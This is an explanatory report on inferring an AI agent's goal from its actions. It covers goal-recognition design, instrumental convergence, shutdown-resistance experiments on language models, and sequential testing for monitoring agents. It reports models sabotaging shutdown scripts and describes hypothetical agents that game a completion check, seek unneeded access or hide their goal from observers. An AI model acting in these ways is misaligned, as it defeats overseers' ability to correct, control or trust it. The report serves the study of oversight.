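Gusmão and colleagues count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first place, so naming many goals raises accuracy. Precision corrects for this by giving a correct answer less credit the more goals it includes.

| Observer | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Goals named at 10% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
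|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark baseline | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returned almost five goals per puzzle, so its large lead over the landmark baseline at 10% of the run is misleading. It improved with more evidence, while GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole run than with a tenth of it. Qwen often returned nothing.

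The percentages in this test mean something different from those in the other studies. Gusmão and colleagues selected actions at random from the whole run, so the 10% sample could include the last and most revealing one. The results therefore don't estimate how accurately a goal can be read from only the first part of a run. The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing, and some answers described the sequence as impossible because of the gaps. The gaps don't explain every error, since GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's frontier model at the time) got the final stack of blocks wrong in one puzzle even with all the actions.

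*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* suggests that it may help to update the probabilities of hypotheses with Bayes' rule instead of asking the language model for them directly. It tested GPT-4o with 20 hypotheses about the food preferences of a person who walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one. When GPT-4o estimated only how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule was used to calculate the probabilities of the hypotheses, the best-fitting one (Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican) received 48.4%. It received 1.2% when GPT-4o estimated those probabilities directly. This was a single scenario, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

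### Why accuracy can stay low late in a run

An observer who reasons well can still be unsure of an agent's goal near the end of its path. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, the Bayesian model's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points in the last tenth of the path, after rising by only 33 points over the previous four tenths. Two places on the same street may share a route until the last corner, and even careful inference can't distinguish them before then.

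Having many candidate goals doesn't necessarily make the right one hard to identify early. With 20 possible attacks on servers, Sequential Inverse Plan Search identified the correct one 65% of the time after a quarter of the run, probably because attacks on different servers soon require different actions. Average accuracy can hide pairs of goals that require the same actions for nearly the whole run, so some researchers calculate the worst case instead.

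Suppose the company tests an observer on equal numbers of database agents with each goal, using the probabilities from the earlier example. Through step 5, the observer can only guess. After step 6, its best rule is to answer "rival" if the agent skipped the comparison and "intended" if it did not. This rule is right for 80% of agents with the rival goal and 90% of those with the intended goal, or 85% overall.

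| Steps seen | Share of the run | Accuracy with equal numbers | Accuracy if 1% have the rival goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 71% | 52.5% | 99% |
| 6 | 86% | 85% | 99% |

The high accuracy in the last column is useless to the company. When only 1% of agents have the rival goal, "intended" is always the more probable answer, even after a skipped comparison. An observer who always gives that answer is right about 99% of agents but never identifies one with the rival goal. When the rival goal is rare, the company needs to know how many of the agents with that goal an observer catches and how many false alarms the observer raises.

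### What the controlled tests leave out

All of the accuracy figures above come from tests in which the observer had a list of possible goals from the start and the true goal was on it. Elhadad and colleagues name this as a limitation of GRAIL. The figures therefore don't measure how well an observer copes with a goal missing from the list.

The runs are also short. In the language-model test, the longest plans, for robots moving containers at a dock, averaged about 52 actions. A software agent may take many more, and accuracy after half of a short run may not carry over to half of a long one. Someone watching a live run also does not usually know when it will end, so they cannot tell what fraction of it they have seen.

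Of these domains, the server attacks are closest to software work, but they take place in a simplified model where each action has a fixed, known effect. A real agent's log contains commands, error messages and file edits, and the observer would first have to work out which of these count as meaningful actions.

Finally, none of the simulated agents was trying to hide its goal. Doering and colleagues assume that pedestrians take roughly the shortest path, and note that adversarial routing would break the link between intention and behaviour. A database agent with the rival goal could hide it by comparing the two databases as often as an honest agent would and then ignoring the result. With equal numbers of each kind of agent, the observer's accuracy after step 6 would be 52.5% instead of 85%.

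## How long two goals can share the same actions

*Goal recognition design* considers the worst case instead of average accuracy. Before any agent acts, an analyst finds the longest sequence of actions that two goals could share, then looks for small changes to the environment that would shorten it. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem and listed airports and computer intrusion among the possible uses. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) combined that work with their later extensions.

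### The longest shared beginning

A sequence of actions is *non-distinctive* if it is the beginning of an optimal plan for at least two of the possible goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* (WCD) of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence:

WCD = max |π|, over all non-distinctive sequences π

Here |π| is the number of actions in π, or their total cost if actions have different costs. Despite the name, a high WCD means the goals are hard to distinguish. A WCD of 0 means the agent's first action always reveals its goal.

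The standard example is a simplified airport terminal. Passengers enter on the bottom row of a grid and walk to the domestic gates at the top left or the international gates at the top right. The domestic gates are six steps away (four up and two left), and the international gates are seven (four up and three right). A passenger can walk straight up for four steps and still be on a shortest route to either, so the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is 4.

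Now suppose the airport puts a barrier directly in front of the entrance, which blocks the first move up. Passengers taking a shortest route must now step left for the domestic gates or right for the international gates, so the WCD falls from 4 to 0. Neither route gets longer, because passengers can walk up a neighbouring column.

Under this definition, a revealed goal stays revealed, because if a sequence fits only one goal, so does every continuation of it. This is not true for observers who work with probabilities, since the goal they consider most likely can change. In Ramírez and Geffner's zigzag example, one goal was the most probable after six moves, but the agent eventually reached another. Keren and colleagues warn that their methods may give the wrong WCD for such an observer.

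### Finding it with an ordinary planner

An analyst could list every shared beginning and keep extending each one until it fits only one goal, but this requires solving new planning problems at every step. Keren and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one search for each pair of goals:

1. Take two goals and imagine two agents that start in the same state, one with each goal.
2. Give the agents a small discount on every action they take together. Once they split up, they act separately at full price.
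3. Have a planning program find the cheapest joint plan. The actions before the split are the longest beginning that the two goals share.
4. Repeat for every pair of goals and take the largest result.

The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport, the two routes take 13 steps in total. With a discount of 0.1 for each shared step, splitting up after four steps reduces the total to 12.6. Staying together for a fifth step would take one agent the wrong way and add two steps to its route, for a total of 14.5. The plan with the lowest total therefore splits after four steps, so the WCD is four.

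Comparing goals in pairs is enough because any beginning that fits three goals also fits any two of them. With 20 goals, there are 190 pairs. On a set of grid problems, this method took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for extending the shared beginnings one action at a time.

### Redesigning the environment before the run

To reduce the WCD, the 2014 method tries forbidding one action, then two, and so on, and rejects any design that makes a goal harder to reach. It tries only actions in the two plans that produced the current WCD, because forbidding any others would leave both plans and their shared beginning unchanged.

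With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this search reduced the WCD in 21% of grid-navigation problems (by an average of 3.45 steps), 47% of problems in a second grid domain (3.36 steps), 14% of delivery problems (3.46 steps) and 9% of block-stacking problems (1 step). These averages presumably count only the problems that improved. In one grid problem, forbidding a single move reduced the WCD from 4 to 0.

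Forbidding an action helps only if the agent has an equally efficient way to reach its goal without it. A less restrictive option is to limit when the agent can take the action, for example by making a passenger collect a key first. This can also backfire. If the airport made all passengers pass through the same square to the right of the entrance, it would lengthen both the domestic route and the stretch the two groups share.

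### Agents that waste steps

The original definition assumes that agents never take an unnecessary step. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) relaxes this assumption by giving each agent a budget of extra steps. A plan then counts as possible for a goal if it is longer than the shortest plan for that goal by no more than the budget.

If passengers can take two extra steps, the airport's WCD rises from 4 to 6, since a passenger bound for either gate could step aside and back before walking up. The single barrier no longer helps, because a passenger can walk around it and continue up the middle, which also takes six steps. Keren and colleagues need three barriers to reduce the WCD to 0.

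A larger budget cannot lower the WCD, because every plan that was possible before remains possible. In the 2019 experiments on computer intrusion, the average WCD was 1.1 for optimal attackers, and 2.7, 3.8 and 4.9 for attackers with one, two and three extra steps. Without some limit, the WCD would be infinite for a Boltzmann agent, which might make any mistake with some small probability and so could wander for any length of time before heading for its goal.

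An agent can also use its extra steps to mislead an observer. In what Keren and colleagues call *bounded deception*, an agent with a sensitive goal follows an optimal route to a different goal for as long as its budget allows. The same kind of search finds the longest such deception. This helps a defender, but an agent that wanted to hide its goal could run the search too.

Forbidding actions still reduced the number of steps two goals could share when agents had a budget. The average reduction ranged from 1.3 steps for block stacking to 4.51 for deliveries, although the delivery problems were smaller and gave agents fewer extra steps. The search checked every necessary combination in only 23% to 58% of problems, depending on the domain, so better designs may exist for the rest.

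### Actions the observer cannot see

If some actions are invisible, two different runs can look the same. The WCD is then the longest run an agent can make before its visible actions fit only one goal.

*Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) describes a truck that delivers parcels between three places. The driver has one of two sets of deliveries to make. Both start with loading the same parcel, and the next action reveals which set it is. The worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the largest number of actions the driver can take without revealing the goal, is therefore 1. If a roof over the depot hides all loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck's journeys. In both cases the truck drives from the first place to the second and then the third, but it returns to the first place in only one of them. The driver can therefore complete the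 other set of deliveries, which takes eight actions, without revealing the goal. This raises the WCD to 8, and adding a sensor to one parcel brings it back to 1.

The two goals no longer stay hidden for the same number of actions. In the truck example, one can stay hidden for at most eight actions and the other for at most five, so the analyst has to check each pair of goals in both directions.

How much the WCD rises depends on which actions are hidden. When Keren and colleagues hid a random 20% of actions in grid navigation, the average WCD rose from 10.36 to 11.1. When they hid loading and unloading in delivery problems, it rose from 3.77 to 4.87. Making four changes to the delivery problems, using a mix of added sensors and forbidden actions, lowered the average to 3.34. Adding sensors alone lowered it to 3.9, and forbidding actions alone lowered it to 3.8.

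The following table gives the results for four of the eight domains in the 2019 experiments, with optimal agents and up to four changes per problem.

| Domain | Average WCD, all actions visible | Average reduction | Problems improved | Average WCD, some actions hidden | Average reduction | Problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 1.29 | 82% | 13.9 | 1.37 | 84% |
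| Stacking blocks | 7.0 | 0.52 | 61% | 9.5 | 1.82 | 76% |
| Moving goods at depots | 1.2 | 0.25 | 23% | 2.3 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Computer intrusion | 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 3.5 | 1.73 | 71% |

Of these, computer intrusion is the closest to a software agent's work. Only making hidden actions visible lowered the WCD there, and no restriction on the attacker's actions did. For a company that monitors software agents, this suggests checking which actions its logs omit before trying to restrict the agents. However, the intrusion problems were small, and the attackers in this comparison took no unnecessary steps.

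### Random outcomes and likely goals

A robot's wheels may slip, so the same action can lead to different places. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues extended the method to such cases in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*. The measure becomes the largest expected cost an agent can incur before it reveals its goal.

In *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) later found that the formal definition did not match this intuitive one. They replaced it with a measure called *all-goals WCD*.

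When outcomes are random, comparing goals in pairs can underestimate how long a robot's goal stays ambiguous. For example, a robot's first move might be the same for goals A, B and C, and send it into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In the left corridor, A and B require the same four moves, while a robot with goal C turns back. In the right corridor, A and C require the same four moves, while a robot with goal B turns back. Comparing A with B alone gives an average shared beginning of 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 moves, and comparing A with C gives the same. But a robot with goal A always makes five moves before an observer can rule out both B and C.

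Wayllace and colleagues also introduced *expected-case distinctiveness*, which weights each goal by its probability of being the true one. Suppose that nine airport passengers in ten leave at once through a side door that nobody bound for a gate would use, and the rest walk four steps before turning towards their gate. The WCD is 4, but the average number of steps before a passenger's goal becomes clear is only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. (This is a simplified version of the calculation, since it ignores chance.)

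The expected case is a better guide for an airport that wants to help most passengers quickly. But a design can score well on it while leaving a rare goal hidden for most of the run, so it is a poor guide for an observer worried about that goal.

*Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) combines random outcomes with agents that may follow a suboptimal policy because their resources are limited.

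### Five shared steps in the database migration

In the database example, suppose every acceptable plan for the intended goal includes the comparison. The two goals then share the first five of seven steps, so the WCD is 5. Expected-case distinctiveness is also 5, whatever the company's prior, because the two goals separate at the same point.

The result depends on what the company counts as a plan for the intended goal. If the company assumes that copying never fails, the most efficient way to get a correct copy is to skip the comparison, so the two goals share the entire run. The same happens if the company allows for careless agents that skip the comparison. Skipping it is eight times as likely under the rival goal, but this doesn't affect the WCD, which depends only on whether an action is possible under each goal.

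Before the run starts, the company could change the task so that the two goals share fewer opening steps. For example, it could make the old database unreadable once the completion check has run. An agent with the intended goal would then have to compare the databases before the check, while an agent with the rival goal would run the check straight after copying. This would lower the WCD from 5 to 4. Reordering the later steps can't lower it further, because both goals need the first four steps.

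Alternatively, the company could refuse to run the check until the agent has made the comparison. Both agents would then take the same seven steps, and the WCD would rise to 7. Keren and colleagues would reject this design because the rival goal would take more steps to reach. The company might still prefer it, since it may value a correct copy more than knowing the agent's goal.

How long the two goals share the same actions also depends on what the log records. If it records changes to the databases but not reads, the comparison does not appear in it. An agent with the intended goal could then complete all seven steps and produce the same log as the other agent. Timestamps might show a gap where the comparison took place, but in the 2016 model the observer cannot tell a hidden action from idleness.

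### What an observer of a software agent may lack

To calculate the WCD, an analyst needs a complete list of the agent's possible actions, including when each is available and what it does. This is feasible for a grid, but a software agent that can write and run its own programs has no fixed list of actions. If the model omits an action, the true WCD might be higher or lower than the calculated one. The company could get closer to a complete model by restricting the agent to a small set of commands, but the agent would then be able to do less.

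Even with a complete model, the calculation may take too long. For the 2019 experiments, Keren and colleagues had to shrink the intrusion, depot and delivery problems so that a planner could solve them optimally within five minutes. When the observations were noisy and agents had even one extra step, the method finished within its 30-minute limit in only one of the eight domains.

The analyst also needs a finite list of goals. Adding a goal creates new pairs to compare, so it can raise the WCD but never lower it. Suppose the database agent's real aim is to persuade the company to approve its work. It might make the comparison just to look thorough, and would then share all seven steps with an agent that has the intended goal. If the WCD is 5, an agent can hide its goal for at least five steps, but the company needs a complete list of goals to be sure that the sixth step will reveal it.

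## Early actions that are useful for almost any goal

The database agent's two goals share their opening steps because both involve copying the tables. Unrelated goals can also call for the same early actions. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to corner the market in tin would both benefit from money, computing power and not being switched off. An *instrumentally convergent* action is one that helps with many different final goals. Such actions often come early in a run, when most of the agent's work is still ahead.

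### The argument for convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that nearly any sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to protect its own existence, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources. An agent that survives can keep working towards its goal, whatever the goal is. If someone changes the goal, the agent will stop working towards the old one.

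Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Together, the two claims imply that agents with a huge range of goals would share a small set of early actions, which makes it hard for an observer to infer an agent's goal from those actions.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the argument's step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will probably do. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the amount of power an agent pursues also matters. Most people sometimes pursue money, which is very different from pursuing it until nobody else has any control. Both points are useful to an observer,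 because an observer can see what an agent pursues and how far it goes.

### Two mathematical versions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent that divides its resources among separate regions of the world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources used at one step produce resources for the next. In this model, even an agent that cares about only one region has reason to take resources from the others whenever it gains more resources than it uses to take them.

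*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many reward functions make a given action optimal. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different place where it can stay forever. If it cares only about where it ends up, it should shut down only if it values that outcome above all three places. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them. Staying on is therefore optimal for the other 18 reward functions, or three quarters of the total.

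An *orbit* is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging the same values among the states. Turner and colleagues prove that if one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, and perhaps more, then at least half of every orbit favours the action with more options. The result depends on symmetry, since swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set.

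*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share from one half to three quarters in one example and shows that more symmetries make the tendency stronger. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could collect after leaving it:

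POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the state, V* is the highest total reward available from that state, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two other states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

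These results are about optimal policies, which trained agents may not have. They also depend on how far ahead the agent plans. If only the next step's reward counts and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, two actions that lead to different single states are equally likely to be best, whatever lies beyond those states. A result that holds for three quarters of reward functions does not imply a 75% chance that a company will train an agent with one of them. Turner and colleagues do not predict when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they leave extending the theory to trained policies to later work.

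### Alarming actions that say little about the goal

The stronger the case for instrumental convergence, the less an observer learns about an agent's goal from a convergent action. If nearly every goal calls for an action, the agent is likely to take it whichever of those goals it has, so the likelihood ratio between any two of those goals is close to 1.

In the database example, suppose that listing the tables, obtaining credentials, reserving space and copying the tables have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 under both goals. All four steps together then have a probability of about 0.93 under each goal, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the rival goal's probability stays at 1%. Even if each step were 1% more likely under the rival goal, the ratio would be only 1.01⁴, or about 1.04, and the rival goal's probability would rise to about 1.04%.

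The company might still be alarmed if the agent obtained administrator credentials, since the agent could use them to delete every customer record. That risk is a good reason to keep a backup or issue narrower credentials. But it is not evidence of what the agent is trying to do, because an agent with the intended goal could delete the records by mistake.

### When acquiring access does reveal something

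An agent can also acquire far more access than its task needs. Suppose the company considers a third possible goal, collecting access for some purpose unrelated to the migration, and gives it a prior of 0.1%. The rival goal of passing the completion check has a prior of 1%, and the intended goal has a prior of 98.9%. The table compares three requests the agent might make. The probabilities for the last two requests are invented.

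| Request | Probability if intended | Probability if rival | Probability if collecting access | Goal probabilities afterwards (intended, rival, collecting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for the two databases | same | same | same | 98.9%, 1%, 0.1% |
| Access to the payroll server | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 86%, 0.9%, 13% |
| Permission to edit the completion check | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 74%, 15%, 11% |

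The payroll request is odd, but it is equally likely under the intended and rival goals, because neither a correct copy nor a passed check requires the payroll server. A company that considered only those two goals would learn nothing from it. If the company also considers the third goal, the request raises that goal's probability from 0.1% to 13%. A request for permission to edit the completion check does help distinguish the rival goal from the intended one, because that permission is more useful to an agent that only wants to pass.

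The calculation depends on how often ordinary agents request access they don't need. If 10% of agents with the intended or rival goal requested payroll access, perhaps because a standard setup script requests access to every server at once, the request would raise the third goal's probability to only 0.3%. The company therefore needs records of what access its agents normally request and an estimate of what the task requires. An unexpected request may also have an innocent explanation, for example if some customer records are on the payroll server.

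Acquiring extra access is especially revealing when it would slow the agent down. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or large stores of resources, and pursuing them would delay the delivery. An observer who saw a supposedly milk-delivering agent renting warehouses would have good reason to doubt that this was its only goal.

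### Does instrumental rationality favour these actions?

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining an agent with random desires. The value the agent gives each possible outcome is drawn independently and symmetrically around an average that is the same for every outcome. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is "acquire resources".

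With three or more options, the probabilities can differ. If the values follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose options with more predictable results. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three options have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This preference for predictability doesn't clearly favour more resources or greater intelligence, and an agent that improves its own mind may find its later choices harder to predict.

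Critics replied that analysing a single decision leaves out the main reason for instrumental convergence, which is that an early action can put an agent in a better position later. Gallow also considers sequences of decisions, and finds that agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its values for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, it will pass up the first prize 80% of the time, because one of the other four is usually its favourite.

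An observer who sees the agent wait learns only that it doesn't want the first prize most. The probability that it most wants any given one of the other four rises from 20% to 25%. If the agent had taken the first prize, the observer would have known its favourite. A convergent action can thus rule out the few goals it doesn't serve while leaving the rest as hard to distinguish as before.

Keeping options open can also conflict with staying alive. Gallow describes an agent that can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires will often choose roulette, because more of its possible plans begin with roulette.

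A critic argued that agents are likely to choose plans that seek power, and Gallow replied that two biases push in opposite directions. There are more such plans, which makes them more likely to be chosen, but their results are less predictable, which makes them less likely to be chosen. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the critic's example.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the possibility of a human overriding the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. This argument doesn't need a distribution over goals, but it covers only agents for which the premises hold.

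*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It defines several kinds of power that count as convergent goals, but proves that none of them can rank every pair of options. When neither option gives an agent more power in this sense, convergence doesn't predict which it will choose. Observing these choices can help distinguish between possible goals, because agents with different goals may choose differently.

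If Gallow is right, early actions such as acquiring resources may reveal more about an agent's goal than Bostrom's argument implies, because fewer goals call for them. This makes little difference to the database example, because the company is choosing between two goals rather than from all possible desires, and both goals require the credentials.

### Would an agent protect its goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute only the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They hold that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it, so they argue that the agent never fails to pursue a goal it has.

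Critics object that the mistake happens earlier. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she knowingly gives up a necessary means to a goal she still has. The paper replies that while an agent still has a goal, it cannot have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. The critics answer that neglecting a necessary means is already irrational, even if the agent hasn't failed yet.

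Other critics, in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, express the dispute in terms of how an agent values the future. It might add up the value of each future state according to its present goal:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Or it might judge each state by the goal it will have by then:

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current goal of making paperclips will refuse to switch to making cakes, because it would then make fewer paperclips. An agent that judges them by whatever goal it has at the time has reason to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

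Southan replied that the argument is not about particular utility functions and does not predict what agents will do. He accepts that preserving a goal usually helps achieve it, and claims only that an agent that abandons its goal is not instrumentally irrational. This concession matters more to an observer than the disagreement, because likelihood ratios depend on what agents do, not on whether their actions are rational.

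If the database agent saves a protected copy of its instructions so that nobody can change them, this suggests that it judges the future by its present goal, but an agent with either goal might do it. If agents often abandon their goals, the early part of a run is weaker evidence of what the agent will pursue later. The timing argument doesn't affect steps 1 to 4 in either case, because listing and copying tables have nothing to do with preserving a goal.

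### Why language models resisted shutdown

Avoiding shutdown is a standard example of an instrumentally convergent action, and in 2025 it led to a dispute about what motivates language models. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. It could either allow the shutdown or disable the shutdown script and finish the problems.

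OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade eventually ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. When it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

An agent that wants to finish its task and an agent that values its own survival both have reason to disable a shutdown script. The likelihood ratio between these motives may therefore be close to 1 however often the sabotage occurs, in which case repeating the same run would not help distinguish them.

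Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind instead changed the instructions in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so saving its answers first counted as resistance. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The table compares their results with those expected under each of three possible motives.

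| Condition | Follows instructions as it understands them | Finishes the task at any cost | Survives at any cost | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Resists | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | Unclear | Resists | Resists | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | Complies | Resists | Resists | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | Complies | Resists | Resists | 100% |
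| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Resists | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model had resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, both when the instructions were clarified and when shutdown came after the task, with about 500 runs per condition. The results are strong evidence against a survival drive powerful enough to override instructions. If such a drive had made Gemini resist in even 1% of runs in the last condition, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

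Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before acting, suggested that its interpretation of the shutdown message also influenced whether it complied. Without advance instructions about shutdown, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the message was part of the puzzle. With an instruction to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this reasoning. An agent that interprets the message as part of the puzzle may disable the script because it infers that the user wants this.

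Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. It disagreed that clearer instructions always solved the problem. In its own tests, codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Some OpenAI models resisted even when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than their own wording, which they did not claim would work everywhere.

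Palisade also said that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour does not explain why the behaviour occurred. It is equally important to know how hard researchers searched for a prompt that produced it. Palisade said it found the original result on about its second attempt, which makes it less likely that the behaviour appears only under one carefully chosen prompt.

Some of Palisade's other results are harder to interpret. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again after shutdown, every model it tested resisted more often. This could indicate a survival motive, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. An outside tester then told models they were in an exercise where, after a shutdown notice, they would earn points only if the shutdown took place. With this prompt, the same warning did not noticeably increase resistance. The tester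 had adjusted the prompt using two of the models, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

The participants also disagreed about what the experiments implied for instrumental convergence. One side distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task from having a lasting preference for survival, and thought clear instructions could control the task-specific behavior. The other side replied that Omohundro and Bostrom's argument never required a lasting preference, because an agent could be just as hard to shut down if it concluded anew in each task that it needed to keep running.

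The results are therefore fairly good evidence against an overriding survival drive, at least in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini under the prompts tested. They do not rule out a weak preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions. For models that still resist under Palisade's clearest prompts, they also don't show whether the models put the task above the instruction, misunderstand the instruction or treat the exercise as a puzzle.

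## How much more observation is needed

An observer who cannot yet tell which of two goals an agent has can keep watching. How much more they need to see depends on how differently agents with the two goals behave, and on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. Statisticians call it *sequential testing* when the observer decides after each observation whether to stop or collect another.

In the database example, one migration gives the company only one chance to see whether the agent compares the two databases. Suppose instead that the company has hundreds of databases. The agent migrates them one after another, with the same seven steps and the same goal each time.

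### Adding up the evidence

Multiplying many likelihood ratios soon produces unwieldy numbers, so statisticians usually add their logarithms. After *t* actions, the running log-likelihood ratio is:

Λₜ = Σ ln [P(aᵢ | sᵢ, rival) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, intended)]

A positive total favours the rival goal, and a negative total favours the intended goal. The earlier probabilities of skipping a comparison were 0.80 under the rival goal and 0.10 under the intended goal, so a skipped comparison adds ln(0.80/0.10), or 2.08, and a completed one adds ln(0.20/0.90), or −1.50. These values are in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

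If the agent has the rival goal, the average amount that each observation adds is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(rival ‖ intended) = Σ P(a | rival) ln [P(a | rival) / P(a | intended)]

The sum runs over the possible actions. For the comparison, the sum is 0.80 × 2.08 − 0.20 × 1.50, or about 1.36 nats. If the agent has the intended goal, the total instead falls by D(intended ‖ rival), about 1.15 nats, per observation. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if each action has the same probability under both goals.

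### When to stop watching

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, turns this total into a decision. The observer first chooses two error rates. The false-alarm rate α is the chance of concluding "rival" when the agent has the intended goal, and the miss rate β is the chance of concluding "intended" when it has the rival goal. The observer then keeps watching until the total reaches one of two boundaries:

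- at ln[(1 − β)/α] or above, conclude "rival"
- at ln[β/(1 − α)] or below, conclude "intended"

If both error rates are 1%, the boundaries are +4.6 and −4.6. The observer stops when the actions are 99 times as likely under one goal as under the other.

The expected number of observations follows from two facts. When the test ends, the total is close to one of the boundaries. If the agent has the rival goal, it is near the upper boundary with probability 1 − β and near the lower one with probability β. And if the observations are independent, the average final total equals the average number of observations multiplied by the average growth per observation. Therefore:

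E[N | rival] ≈ {(1 − β) ln[(1 − β)/α] + β ln[β/(1 − α)]} / D(rival ‖ intended)

With both error rates at 1%, the top line is 0.99 × 4.595 − 0.01 × 4.595, or about 4.50 nats.

| What the company watches | Probability under rival goal | Probability under intended goal | Growth per observation (nats) | Observations needed if rival | Observations needed if intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent runs the check | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 | about 270 | about 218 |
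| Whether it skips the comparison | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.36 | about 3.3 | about 3.9 |
| Whether it copies the tables | same | same | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

When the divergence is zero, the total never changes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that no test on an AI agent can do better than random guessing if both hypotheses predict the same observations.

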